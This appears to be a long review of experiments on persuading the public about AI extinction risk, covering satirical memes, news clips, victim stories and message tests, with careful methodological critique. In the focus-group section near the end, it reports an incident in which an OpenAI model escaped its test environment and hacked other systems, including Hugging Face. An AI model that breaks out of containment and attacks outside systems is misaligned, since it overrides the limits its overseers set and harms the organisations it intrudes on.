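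*The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* reports experiments in which humour changed people's feelings but not their attitudes. In one, 489 people received one of three versions of a message about climate change, two funny and one without humour. Average attitude scores were 78 and 80 for the funny versions and 79 for the version without humour. People who received either funny version were less angry, and one of the funny versions also left people less worried, at 3.3 against 4.1 for the version without humour. A second experiment, on student debt, had 543 participants and again found no reliable difference in attitudes.

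The effect on worry is a problem for anyone who uses jokes to raise concern about AI. Someone might accept that advanced AI is dangerous, enjoy the joke, and come away feeling that the matter is less urgent. But a lighter tone might keep people reading who would otherwise avoid the subject out of fear. The climate experiment could not test this because its participants had no chance to avoid the message.

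A funny message can also seem more effective than it is if nobody tests a serious one alongside it. *Increasing the willingness to participate in organ donation through humorous health communication* reports a laboratory experiment in which 144 people listened to a funny or a neutral podcast. Listeners rated the funny podcast at 5.2 for humour and the neutral one at 2.3, but attitudes to organ donation improved after both. Without the neutral podcast for comparison, the jokes would have seemed responsible for an improvement that plain information also produced.

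### Experiments with image memes

A speaker has minutes to make a case in a video, monologue or podcast, but only about a dozen words in an image meme. Research on humour in social media rarely measures whether people change their minds. Only five of the studies in the review *Humor in Social Media Health Communication*, about one in six, measured attitudes. The others measured outcomes such as perceptions, intentions or willingness to engage with a post.

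The most relevant recent experiment tested whether memes make people want to learn more. Zerback, Johann and Haas (2026), in *Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults?*, recruited 584 Swiss people aged 18 to 30 two weeks before a national vote in February 2022. The vote covered a ban on tobacco advertising aimed at children and a change to a tax companies pay when they raise capital. Everyone first read a short neutral description of the vote. The researchers randomly assigned them to see two memes about one of these issues, two memes on everyday subjects such as cats, or no memes.

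One political meme used the "distracted boyfriend" picture, in which a man turns to stare at a passing woman while his girlfriend looks on in disgust. The man was labelled as the Swiss government, the girlfriend as protecting children from tobacco, and the passing woman as tobacco advertising. In the non-political version, a cat ignored an expensive cat tree for a cardboard box.

People who saw political memes rated their interest in the issue 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw no memes, and they rated its importance 0.27 points higher. But the non-political memes also raised interest by 0.22 points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The political content may therefore have added only 0.13 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the non-political memes put people in a better mood or made them more engaged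 with the survey. The importance ratings are better evidence that the political memes had an effect, because the non-political memes did not clearly raise them.

Participants then chose which of four articles they would like to read, or none. Two were about the vote, one was about the Winter Olympics and one was about a lack of rain and snow. The political memes had almost no overall effect on whether people chose the article about the issue in their memes. This is evidence against the idea that memes lead people to read something longer. Followers of Trolley Problem Memes also mostly ignored its links to causes. However, participants saw only two memes in a survey, while someone who follows a meme page for a year might see hundreds.

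The researchers thought some participants had not understood the memes. Participants rated how well they could explain them on a five-point scale, averaging 3.2 for the political memes and 3.8 for the others. Those who felt able to explain the political memes were also more interested in the issue. Understanding the memes may have increased their interest, or people who were already interested may have understood more. AI safety memes could do worse without the description of the jokes' subject that all the participants in Switzerland had just read.

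Research on vaccines suggests that memes may be more likely to persuade newcomers to a topic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2022) tested memes about opponents of vaccination in *Preliminary evidence that brief exposure to vaccination-related internet memes may influence intentions*. PsyPost's *Exposure to humorous memes about anti-vaxxers boosts intention* (2022) reports that the memes increased people's intention to get vaccinated in the earlier studies, but that the effect weakened after the first effective vaccine was announced. Geniole suggests that memes may shift opinions only on "topics or decisions that have not been carefully considered or contemplated."

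If that explanation is right, a person who has never thought about AI and extinction should be easier to persuade than someone who has argued about it for years. The explanation is plausible but not established. The researchers randomly assigned the memes, but they could not randomly assign whether people saw them before or after the announcement. The announcement also changed more than how much people had thought about vaccines, because before it they were stating an intention about a product that did not yet exist. Memes about opponents of vaccination also suggest that the sensible majority supports it, and memes about an AI risk that most people have never heard of may not create the same social pressure.

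Political memes on more familiar subjects have had mixed results. In one online experiment with American adults, memes about immigration changed opinions overall, while memes about gun control did not. Memes had an effect when they supported a participant's own party, but little when they challenged it. This differential response, which Coppock did not find with a newspaper article, would make sense if memes work largely as group cues. In *The impact of political memes*, a researcher posting as crazytoms2000 describes their own longer-running experiment, which found no direct persuasion. Participants did not become more left-wing when assigned to see left-wing memes, or more right-wing when assigned to see right-wing ones.

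A meme can be a poor way to make people believe a particular claim, even people who already share its point of view. Molina (2025), in *Do people believe in misleading information disseminated via memes?*, showed participants misleading posts about crime or taxes, as a meme, as text or as text with an explanation. People found posts that fitted their identity more credible in every format, but the advantage was smaller for memes, because memes that fitted their identity made them angry.

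### What a newcomer could take from one AI-risk meme

A newcomer can understand the cartoon about the chief executive who warns of extinction but takes no questions until after the product launch, because everyone knows what a product launch is. The shoggoth is much harder to understand without special knowledge. The cartoon could therefore attract a newcomer's attention, and it might teach them that people who build AI talk about extinction. That would be a gain in knowledge, the outcome on which humour has its largest average effect.

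Lowering the urge to argue back would help less, because a person who has never thought about extinction from AI has few objections for a joke to suppress. It matters more for a sceptic, such as a programmer who has already decided that language models are only elaborate autocomplete. Even then, the joke contains no reason to change that opinion.

Discounting is the greater danger, and prior knowledge makes a large difference. Someone who follows AI knows that the heads of real AI companies have warned of extinction while continuing to build more powerful systems. For that person, the cartoon exaggerates only the timing. A newcomer can't tell which part the cartoonist made up, and may assume it was the warning. They might also conclude that an executive who launches the product anyway can't believe the warning, and that talk of extinction is a way to sell software. That is close to the opposite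 of what an AI safety group would want them to think. If a sleeper effect did occur, it could preserve this misunderstanding as easily as the intended point.

Counting likes would not show whether people misread the warnings as marketing, and asking how interested they are might not either. Someone who misreads the warnings this way could still become more curious about AI companies and rate the subject as more important.

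The experiments also measured effects only on people who looked at the content. Yeo and colleagues kept participants on the page for at least ten seconds, and Zerback and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than four seconds on the pages with the memes. The same images would probably have smaller effects in a feed, although repeated exposure could make up some of the difference. Yeo and colleagues also asked Americans about AI in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and people rated how well informed they were at 4.2 out of 7. If memes work mainly on people who haven't made up their minds, jokes about AI in general probably have fewer people to persuade now, though many may still never have considered whether AI could cause extinction.

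## Short news clips and articles about AI extinction risk

The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023) reported one of the first direct tests of whether short pieces about AI and extinction change people's minds. The Observatory is a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public about it. In December 2022 it began ten online surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants in each survey answered questions, watched the same video or read the same article, and immediately answered the questions again. The videos and articles included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a 500-word explainer from Vox and two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

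These clips and articles are not memes, but the participants were much closer to newcomers than the followers of a meme page are. Before seeing any of the content, only about 7% named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They had also signed up to take surveys, so an interest in AI had not brought them to the content.

### What the Observatory counted

The study had two main indicators of awareness. For "Human Extinction Events", participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction within the next century. The study counted a participant's awareness as raised if they ranked AI higher the second time, or named it for the first time. For "Human Extinction Percentage", participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in that period, and the study counted their awareness as raised if the estimate went up. For example, someone might first list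 nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, and put the risk from AI at 5%. If after the clip they ranked AI second and put the risk at 10%, their awareness would count as raised on both indicators.

Between 26% and 64% of participants showed raised awareness on the first indicator, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. The mean estimate of the risk from AI rose 6.8 percentage points, from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did better than articles by 4.8, which appears to mean percentage points on the risk estimate.

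The 40% is weaker evidence than it sounds. People who have just read that AI could end humanity may list it as a possible cause of extinction because it is fresh in their minds, or because they can guess what the researchers hope to hear. A control group would have helped, because people may change their answers simply because they are asked twice. News events, which a control group helps account for in a survey that lasts weeks, are unlikely to matter in one that takes a few minutes.

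The scoring rule makes this worse, because it counted a fall in someone's estimate as "no effect". Suppose 50 people watch a clip that does nothing. Ten guess five points higher the second time, ten guess five points lower, and 30 repeat their first answer. The average has not changed, but 20% of viewers would count as having raised awareness. When a reader of the Observatory's summary raised this objection, the reply was that the full paper also analysed average changes. The rise in the average from 13.5% to 20.3% avoids the problem, since falls pull an average down. But it could mean that everyone's estimate rose a little, or that one person in ten added 68 points and nobody else changed their answer.

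The advantage for video is even harder to interpret. The videos and articles differed in much more than format. For example, one *Trouw* article argued that the Dutch government's digital agenda should be more ambitious, while one video was titled "Elon Musk LAST WARNING". There were also only ten items, so one clip could account for much of the videos' lead. The CNN clip did so much better than expected that the Observatory later called it an outlier. Readers disagreed about why. One suggested Hawking's reputation. Another replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with the writer and filmmaker James Barrat, who is a very smooth speaker.

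### A second round in April 2023

The Observatory's follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 per item, and added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
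| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |

The two Fox News items, a video and an article, are the closest thing here to a comparison of formats within one outlet. The video raised people's estimate of the risk about twice as much as the article did, but raised their concern slightly less. Each survey had only 50 people, so neither difference is strong evidence that format matters.

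The Observatory thought that trusted outlets were more effective. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. But the Fox News video raised the estimate about as much as The Economist did. The participants came from Prolific, a survey recruitment website. A reader of the first study pointed out that Prolific users lean liberal and are unusually well educated. A more conservative sample might have ranked the outlets differently.

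The Observatory campaigns on AI risk, so it has a reason to want such tests to succeed, and it chose the items, the questions and the scoring. It does not seem to have hidden awkward results, however, since it reported that an article by its founder, Barten, had one of the two smallest effects on people's estimates. The follow-up also contains an arithmetic error. Between the two rounds, the share of people who named AI before seeing anything rose from 6.9% to 12.3%, which is an increase of 78% rather than the 178% reported.

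Neither round included a follow-up to test whether the effects lasted. The first summary mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, which gives some reason to hope that these did too. Public awareness has grown since then. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) estimates, using what it admits is a rough measure, that 34% name AI as an extinction risk unprompted. The same clips would now reach fewer people to whom the idea is new.

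### Tests with a control group

Two later projects randomly assigned people to read about AI risk or to read nothing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, each with a short lead text. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

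The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which was the researchers' main question. A headline with a line or two beneath it is not much longer than a meme, so very short content can change opinions about AI risk at least a little.

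The size of the shift is less clear. In the first experiment, the capability question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone could come to think that AI might be capable of ending humanity and still not expect it to. Hoes and Gilardi saw that the question mixed different things, and later asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third experiment, the headlines raised capability ratings by 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but that result was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

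The other project tested whole articles. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles on AI risk or none. The articles differed mainly in emotional tone. Of those who read the most frightening one, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, but it did include a comparison with people who read nothing, which neither of the Observatory's rounds had.

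These experiments make it likely that the Observatory's surveys picked up a real effect. They can't show how much of the 6.8 points was real, because they used different questions and texts.

### Is video more persuasive than text?

To compare formats fairly, researchers have to keep the content the same. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) did this in two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. The first used 48 political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 widely watched YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each of up to three or four messages, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the visuals, or see nothing.

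One clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college. The researchers asked people who had seen or read it whether they believed Sanders had really said this. They asked everyone, including the control group, whether public college should be free.

| Comparison | Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video against transcript | Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
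| Video against transcript | Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Video against transcript | Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Video against transcript | Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transcript against nothing | Agreement with the message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By the same conversion used for the humour results, a difference of 0.26 means a randomly chosen viewer would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, and a difference of 0.08 means about 52%.

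Video therefore did much more to convince people that something had happened than to change what they thought about it. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that video is easier to take in than text, and that information feels truer when it takes less effort to process. But footage of Sanders shows only that he said college should be free. It is no better than a transcript as evidence that he is right, so it gives a viewer who thinks the policy costs too much no more reason to support it.

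Similarly, a clip of Hawking can prove that he warned about AI, but not that he was right. Newcomers might still treat his warning as a strong reason to worry, because they know he was a great physicist and know almost nothing else about the question. If so, being sure that Hawking gave the warning could matter more than being sure what Sanders said about college, a subject on which most Americans already have an opinion. The 72 clips don't settle this, because none was about a risk that viewers were hearing about for the first time.

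Video's advantage was "minimal", as the study's title puts it, only in absolute terms. Reading a transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 compared with seeing nothing, and video added another 0.08 and 0.11. Video roughly doubled the effect of text, though both effects were small. The Observatory's figures may show a similar proportion. If half of its ten items were videos, a lead of 4.8 points would mean that articles raised the average estimate by 4.4 points and videos by 9.2. The two studies' results on video may therefore differ less than they seem to, though only one study kept the content constant.

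The true gap may be smaller, because a transcript is duller than a well-written article and a good writer might do better. It may also be larger, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check that they had watched and heard a test clip. As in the experiments on humour, the results therefore leave out any difference in how many people would have paid attention. MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* reports that Wittenberg went on to study whether video's real advantage is that it captures and holds attention.

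*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a newer experiment on foreign policy, suggests that detail may matter more than format. It compared an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and a short written scenario. The video changed policy preferences no more than the plain long text. All three longer versions beat the short one on every measure except attentiveness. This is a bad sign for memes, which contain even less detail than the short scenario. The Observatory also found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more, although the articles differed in many other ways.

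Short videos can still change people's attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* cites an experiment on immigration and welfare policy in which videos averaging 52 seconds did so. Randomised tests of similarly short clips about AI extinction are hard to find.

### Asking people whether they changed

Wilson ran a pilot study with 100 American participants in 2025. After reading a short text, 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 21% said "much more concerned". 81% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation of AI. Participants spent an average of about three minutes on the whole survey, including the reading.

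Each participant read one of four texts. One summarised experts' warnings, and another explained how an AI system could cause harm by pursuing its goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The fourth was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Wilson recruited the first 20 participants from friends and family, and the other 80 through Prolific for about $126.

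The study did not measure participants' concern before they read the text. Afterwards, participants reported whether reading it had affected their concern by choosing one of five answers: less concerned, no change, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Someone who clicked at random would report more concern 60% of the time. A friend of the author might also hesitate to answer "no change". Even honest participants had to remember how worried they were three minutes earlier, and those who were already worried might have chosen "more concerned" to show agreement with the text. The 79% could therefore include many people whose existing concern was reinforced or who were just being polite, along with any who were won over.

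Random assignment does not solve this, because all four groups read a warning about AI. It allows a comparison only between the texts. The story about losing control had the highest average score, 1.88 on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), and the text on literal goals had the lowest, 1.24. With 25 readers per text, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Wilson also reports an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 and interprets it as a moderate impact on concern. But Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would have been zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

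Campaigners still use methods that measure reactions more directly than changes of mind. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to messages on AI risk and turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about each moment. Engagious found that a storyline in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with present-day problems before moving on to catastrophe. These dial tests can help a campaign choose its words, but a parent who turns the dial up at a line about harm to children may already have agreed with it.

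## Emotional stories and everyday harms

Warnings about extinction, such as the CNN clip about Stephen Hawking, have no victim for the audience to picture, because the disaster hasn't happened. Other harms from AI already have victims, and some campaigners think those victims' stories would move people more. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, examined the common belief that people will spend more to save a known person than someone who exists only as a statistic. For example, a town might raise a fortune to rescue a child from a well but refuse to pay for a road barrier that would save one child a year.

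### One victim or many

Tabi Ward looked for this effect with AI in an honours thesis, and the research team described the experiment in a forum post, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, then edited them for consistency. Each story had one version about a single victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. The team recruited 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific. Each participant rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

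Concern rose whichever version people read. The post describes no control group, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. Comparing the two versions avoids this problem, because both groups answered twice. Concern was 0.06 points higher after the single-victim stories than after the statistical ones. If the versions were equally effective, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. But the gap is very small, equivalent to six readers in every 100 answering one point higher and the rest answering the same.

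The team attributed the gap to vividness. Participants had rated how vivid their story was and how controllable the risk seemed. The team used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that goes through an intermediate step and the part left over. About 0.04 of the 0.06 points went through vividness, almost nothing went through control, and 0.02 was left over. Because the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the team concluded that vividness fully explained the effect.

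That conclusion is too strong. The results are also compatible with a remainder as large as the whole 0.06. In addition, the team decided who read about a victim but could not decide who found the story vivid. A reader who was already frightened by the end might have called the story vivid for that reason, in which case the concern came first. (A chart caption in the post has the single-victim stories as less vivid, but this contradicts the rest of the analysis and is probably a slip.)

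The most compelling story was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was set in the future, whereas the others drew on news reports, so an invented victim can apparently work too. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to dramatise extinction, although nerve agents already exist and readers know what they do. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, one reader doubted that the result applied to extinction, because very specific scenarios seemed to backfire. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone with microscopic robots may decide that such robots are impossible and dismiss the danger too.

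Another reader supported vivid communication but thought concern was a poor target unless people also came to understand something true. Suppose two people read about a man whom police arrested because facial recognition software mistook him for someone else. Both might report the same increase in concern, even if one learned that the software makes mistakes and officers can trust it too much, while the other concluded that computers have begun to turn on people. The team had anticipated part of this objection. It said it was not judging whether more concern would be good, and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too concerned about nuclear power.

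### Which messages people say would make them act

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and begin with harms close to home. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public behind AI regulation.

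In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and participants picked the most and least compelling. They saw each message three or four times on average.

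This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from giving everything a high rating. A message's score rises when people choose it as the best of four and falls when they choose it as the worst. If 100 people see a message, its score is positive if 40 choose it as best and 15 as worst, and about zero if 25 choose it as best and 25 as worst.

Messages about jobs ranked highest. The three messages about children also did very well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

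Everyday harms didn't always beat catastrophes in these results. Inequality and mental health both did worse than weapons of mass destruction. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, but even without it the theme scored only about zero. The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last across all demographics, but it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages that stated a risk plainly did better than those that told an emotional story. This may not conflict with Ward's result, because a one-sentence message leaves little room for a victim whom readers can get to know.

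MaxDiff can't show whether any message would make someone act. Respondents have to choose a best and a worst message from each set of four, even if all of them are persuasive or none is. The researchers' focus groups also give reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

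In a later British trial, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. If the trial used the eight conditions planned in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding proposal for its experiments, each group had over 400 people.

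Extinction therefore did badly in two countries and with two methods, which is better evidence than either study alone. But the index seems to score each harm relative to the best one, so a score of 14 doesn't measure how many people became willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers the whole sample and isn't broken down by harm. The order of the other harms also depends on which ones researchers include. Environmental damage came first in Britain but was not among the American test's six themes. That result is plausible, since Brodeur also found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation.

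The forum post also compares about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is much weaker, because signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a protest.

### Three explanations for why extinction does badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people might not respond to warnings about extinction. They acknowledge that they are extending findings from other subjects and have no direct experiments showing that these mechanisms apply to AI.

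People who read about extinction in experiments generally became more worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi found this with headlines, and Johanna found it even with a frightening article. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event raised its median estimate of the risk from 50% to 70%. Terror management theory predicts otherwise. It holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the reminder. A message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then get attention but fail to persuade. All the people in these studies had agreed to read or listen, so avoidance could still matter in a social media feed, but it doesn't seem to stop people from changing their minds once they are paying attention.

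The paper's own examples count against this explanation too. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public. They say it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and others had learned about Hiroshima at school. That may explain why nuclear war felt real to them, but a film about mass death should still have triggered the defences that terror management theory predicts. News reports about teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots should have triggered them too, yet the paper uses internet searches to show that these reports attracted far more interest than warnings about extinction.

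Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's ability on some measure doubles every six months, it will reach four times its starting level after one year and 1,024 times after five. Someone who saw the first year's growth and expected the same increase each year would predict only 16 times after five years. Earlier research has found this error even among highly educated people who know about it. The error could make *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, seem absurd. But someone can believe that AI might cause human extinction without doing this calculation, and one-sentence messages have little room to describe growth rates. The bias may explain why people think the danger is far off, but it less convincingly explains why they prefer a message about jobs, since fears that AI will soon replace workers also depend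 on fast progress.

The remaining explanation is that extinction seems to have nothing to do with people's own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Better memory isn't the same as persuasion, but two preregistered experiments in a newer project, *The As-If Machine* (2026), tested something closer to the paper's claim. People worked with an AI to write a personalised story about a distant policy risk. The risks felt 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer after this than after a text written by an expert. Effects on policy views were less consistent. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the personalised story changed views on satellite cybersecurity by 0.67 standard deviations but on science funding by only 0.10, which could be chance.

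Making a risk personal therefore seems to make it feel closer, which may or may not change what people want done about it. In the experiments, specific details also made scenarios more vivid but gave people more to dispute, much as the LessWrong reader feared. This explanation has the best support of the three, though neither experiment was about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They accept that a widely reported death can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but they value these stories for drawing attention to AI as a political issue. Ward's critic raised the same problem, that a campaign can increase concern by giving people a less accurate idea of the danger.

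### Why "AI safety" does well in other surveys

Rethink Priorities, which also analysed the EA Survey, got results that seem to contradict the message tests. *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* reports three pilot studies of how much people like the names and descriptions of various causes. In the third, about 1,200 British adults rated several of them from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows how often a randomly chosen person would rate AI safety above the other item.

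| Item | Average liking (1 to 7) | AI safety rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Global catastrophic risk reduction was also the topic people most wanted to learn about, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Longtermism did badly in the second study too, in which about 2,100 Americans saw the names of ideas, their descriptions, or both. It was unpopular even when people saw only the description, so the idea itself seems to put people off, not just the name. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also suggests that substance matters more than wording. Reading about AI's risks affected people's views, while describing AI in human terms had almost no effect.

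Both sets of results could be right, because the researchers measured different things and made different comparisons. An electrician might rate AI safety above longtermism because making AI safe sounds sensible and the distant future seems irrelevant, but still be more likely to contact a representative after a message about losing work than one about extinction. Liking a cause takes no effort, and few people object to safety. Rethink Priorities compared AI safety with ideas such as effective altruism and longtermism, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about extinction with messages about jobs and children.

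Differences between the audiences may have contributed, since Rethink Priorities ran its third study in Britain and Trippenbach and colleagues ran theirs in the United States. However, Social Change Lab found that extinction ranked last in Britain too, so nationality is unlikely to be the main reason.

The most important difference may be that people can hear "AI safety" without thinking of extinction. In its first study, Rethink Priorities tested a moderate and a more controversial description of each of eight causes with about 1,400 Americans. For AI risk, the moderate description was about ensuring that AI is safe "through research and regulation", and the controversial one was about threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the gap varied widely between causes. There was no apparent difference for pandemics, even though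 the controversial version mentioned the possible "destruction of humanity". This is further evidence that mentioning mass death does not always repel people. Rethink Priorities suspects that COVID-19 had made such warnings about pandemics seem less alarmist.

The ratings are still preliminary. Participants in the third study rated every item, which invites comparisons they might not make if they saw only one. Rethink Priorities cautioned against relying heavily on its pilots until it had repeated them with more wordings. The forum post *Long-termism vs existential risk* describes an earlier message test by the organisation in which educated members of the public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk.

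Intuition is not a reliable substitute for such tests. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of its studies, and the markets got four of six questions wrong. Bettors expected British people to prefer effective giving to AI safety, for example, and to be keener to learn about pandemic preparedness.

### Starting with the present and moving to the future

Campaigners might be able to use everyday harms to introduce the risk of extinction, instead of choosing between the two. Engagious tried this in its dial tests in July and August 2026. Its script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to recent warning signs and possible catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

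In the first round, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect and made warnings about future dangers seem less like scaremongering.

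This fits the idea that people take a danger more seriously when they have a real example. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that AI risk can sound like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Engagious doesn't report testing the opposite order, with catastrophe first, so the results can't show that starting with present harms helped. The summary omits who paid for the research, how many people took part and what scores they gave. It is weak evidence about the public, though useful to someone writing a speech.

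### Is a worried parent a supporter of AI safety?

Suppose a father who had never thought about chatbots reads that one gave a lonely teenager dangerous advice, and he now wants companies to test them before release. If AI safety means preventing any serious harm from AI, the story has won him over to part of it. But many advocates also want him to believe that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and the story gives him no reason to think so.

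Trippenbach and colleagues think people may not need to believe in catastrophic risks to support rules that reduce them. In their theory, anger about visible harms creates demand for such rules, including testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security combined into environmental policy. Engagious found some support for this among its participants, who backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included a "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems for risks.

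Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that the theory could also fail. Politicians might respond to the father's anger with an age limit and do nothing more. Character.AI, which offers AI companions, barred under-18s from open-ended chats after a wave of lawsuits. Such a limit may address much of his concern, but it does nothing about a more powerful model that another company is training. People who oppose a local data centre might likewise be satisfied if the developer builds it elsewhere.

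*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a more hopeful precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in Britain, a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and the campaign that followed helped bring about the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended the law to AI chatbots. Public anger about one harm led to much broader rules, but these mainly concern what people encounter online. This doesn't show that such anger would also lead to limits on models that could cause a catastrophe without interacting with children at all.

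A more ambitious version of the theory is that believing in one danger also leads people to believe in others, so that the father eventually worries about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found weak evidence that beliefs spread in the opposite direction, from extinction to immediate harms. In their first experiment, headlines about extinction also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points out of 5. In the third experiment, the increase was 0.12 and was no longer statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Advocates who start with jobs or children need evidence that concern spreads from present harms to extinction.

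Advocates may also lose part of their message if they choose whichever version people like best. *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* says that talking about global catastrophic risks probably attracts more support than talking about longtermism, but raises concerns about what the change leaves out. To someone thinking only of people alive today, a disaster that kills 99% of them is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. Many longtermists think extinction is far worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. A person won over by the popular version could therefore disagree with longtermists about which disasters matter most.

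One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports regulation but thinks that extinction risk is "massively overblown" and that talking about it helps AI companies with their marketing. The reader would not join a movement focused solely on extinction, but would join one about the harms that AI is already causing.

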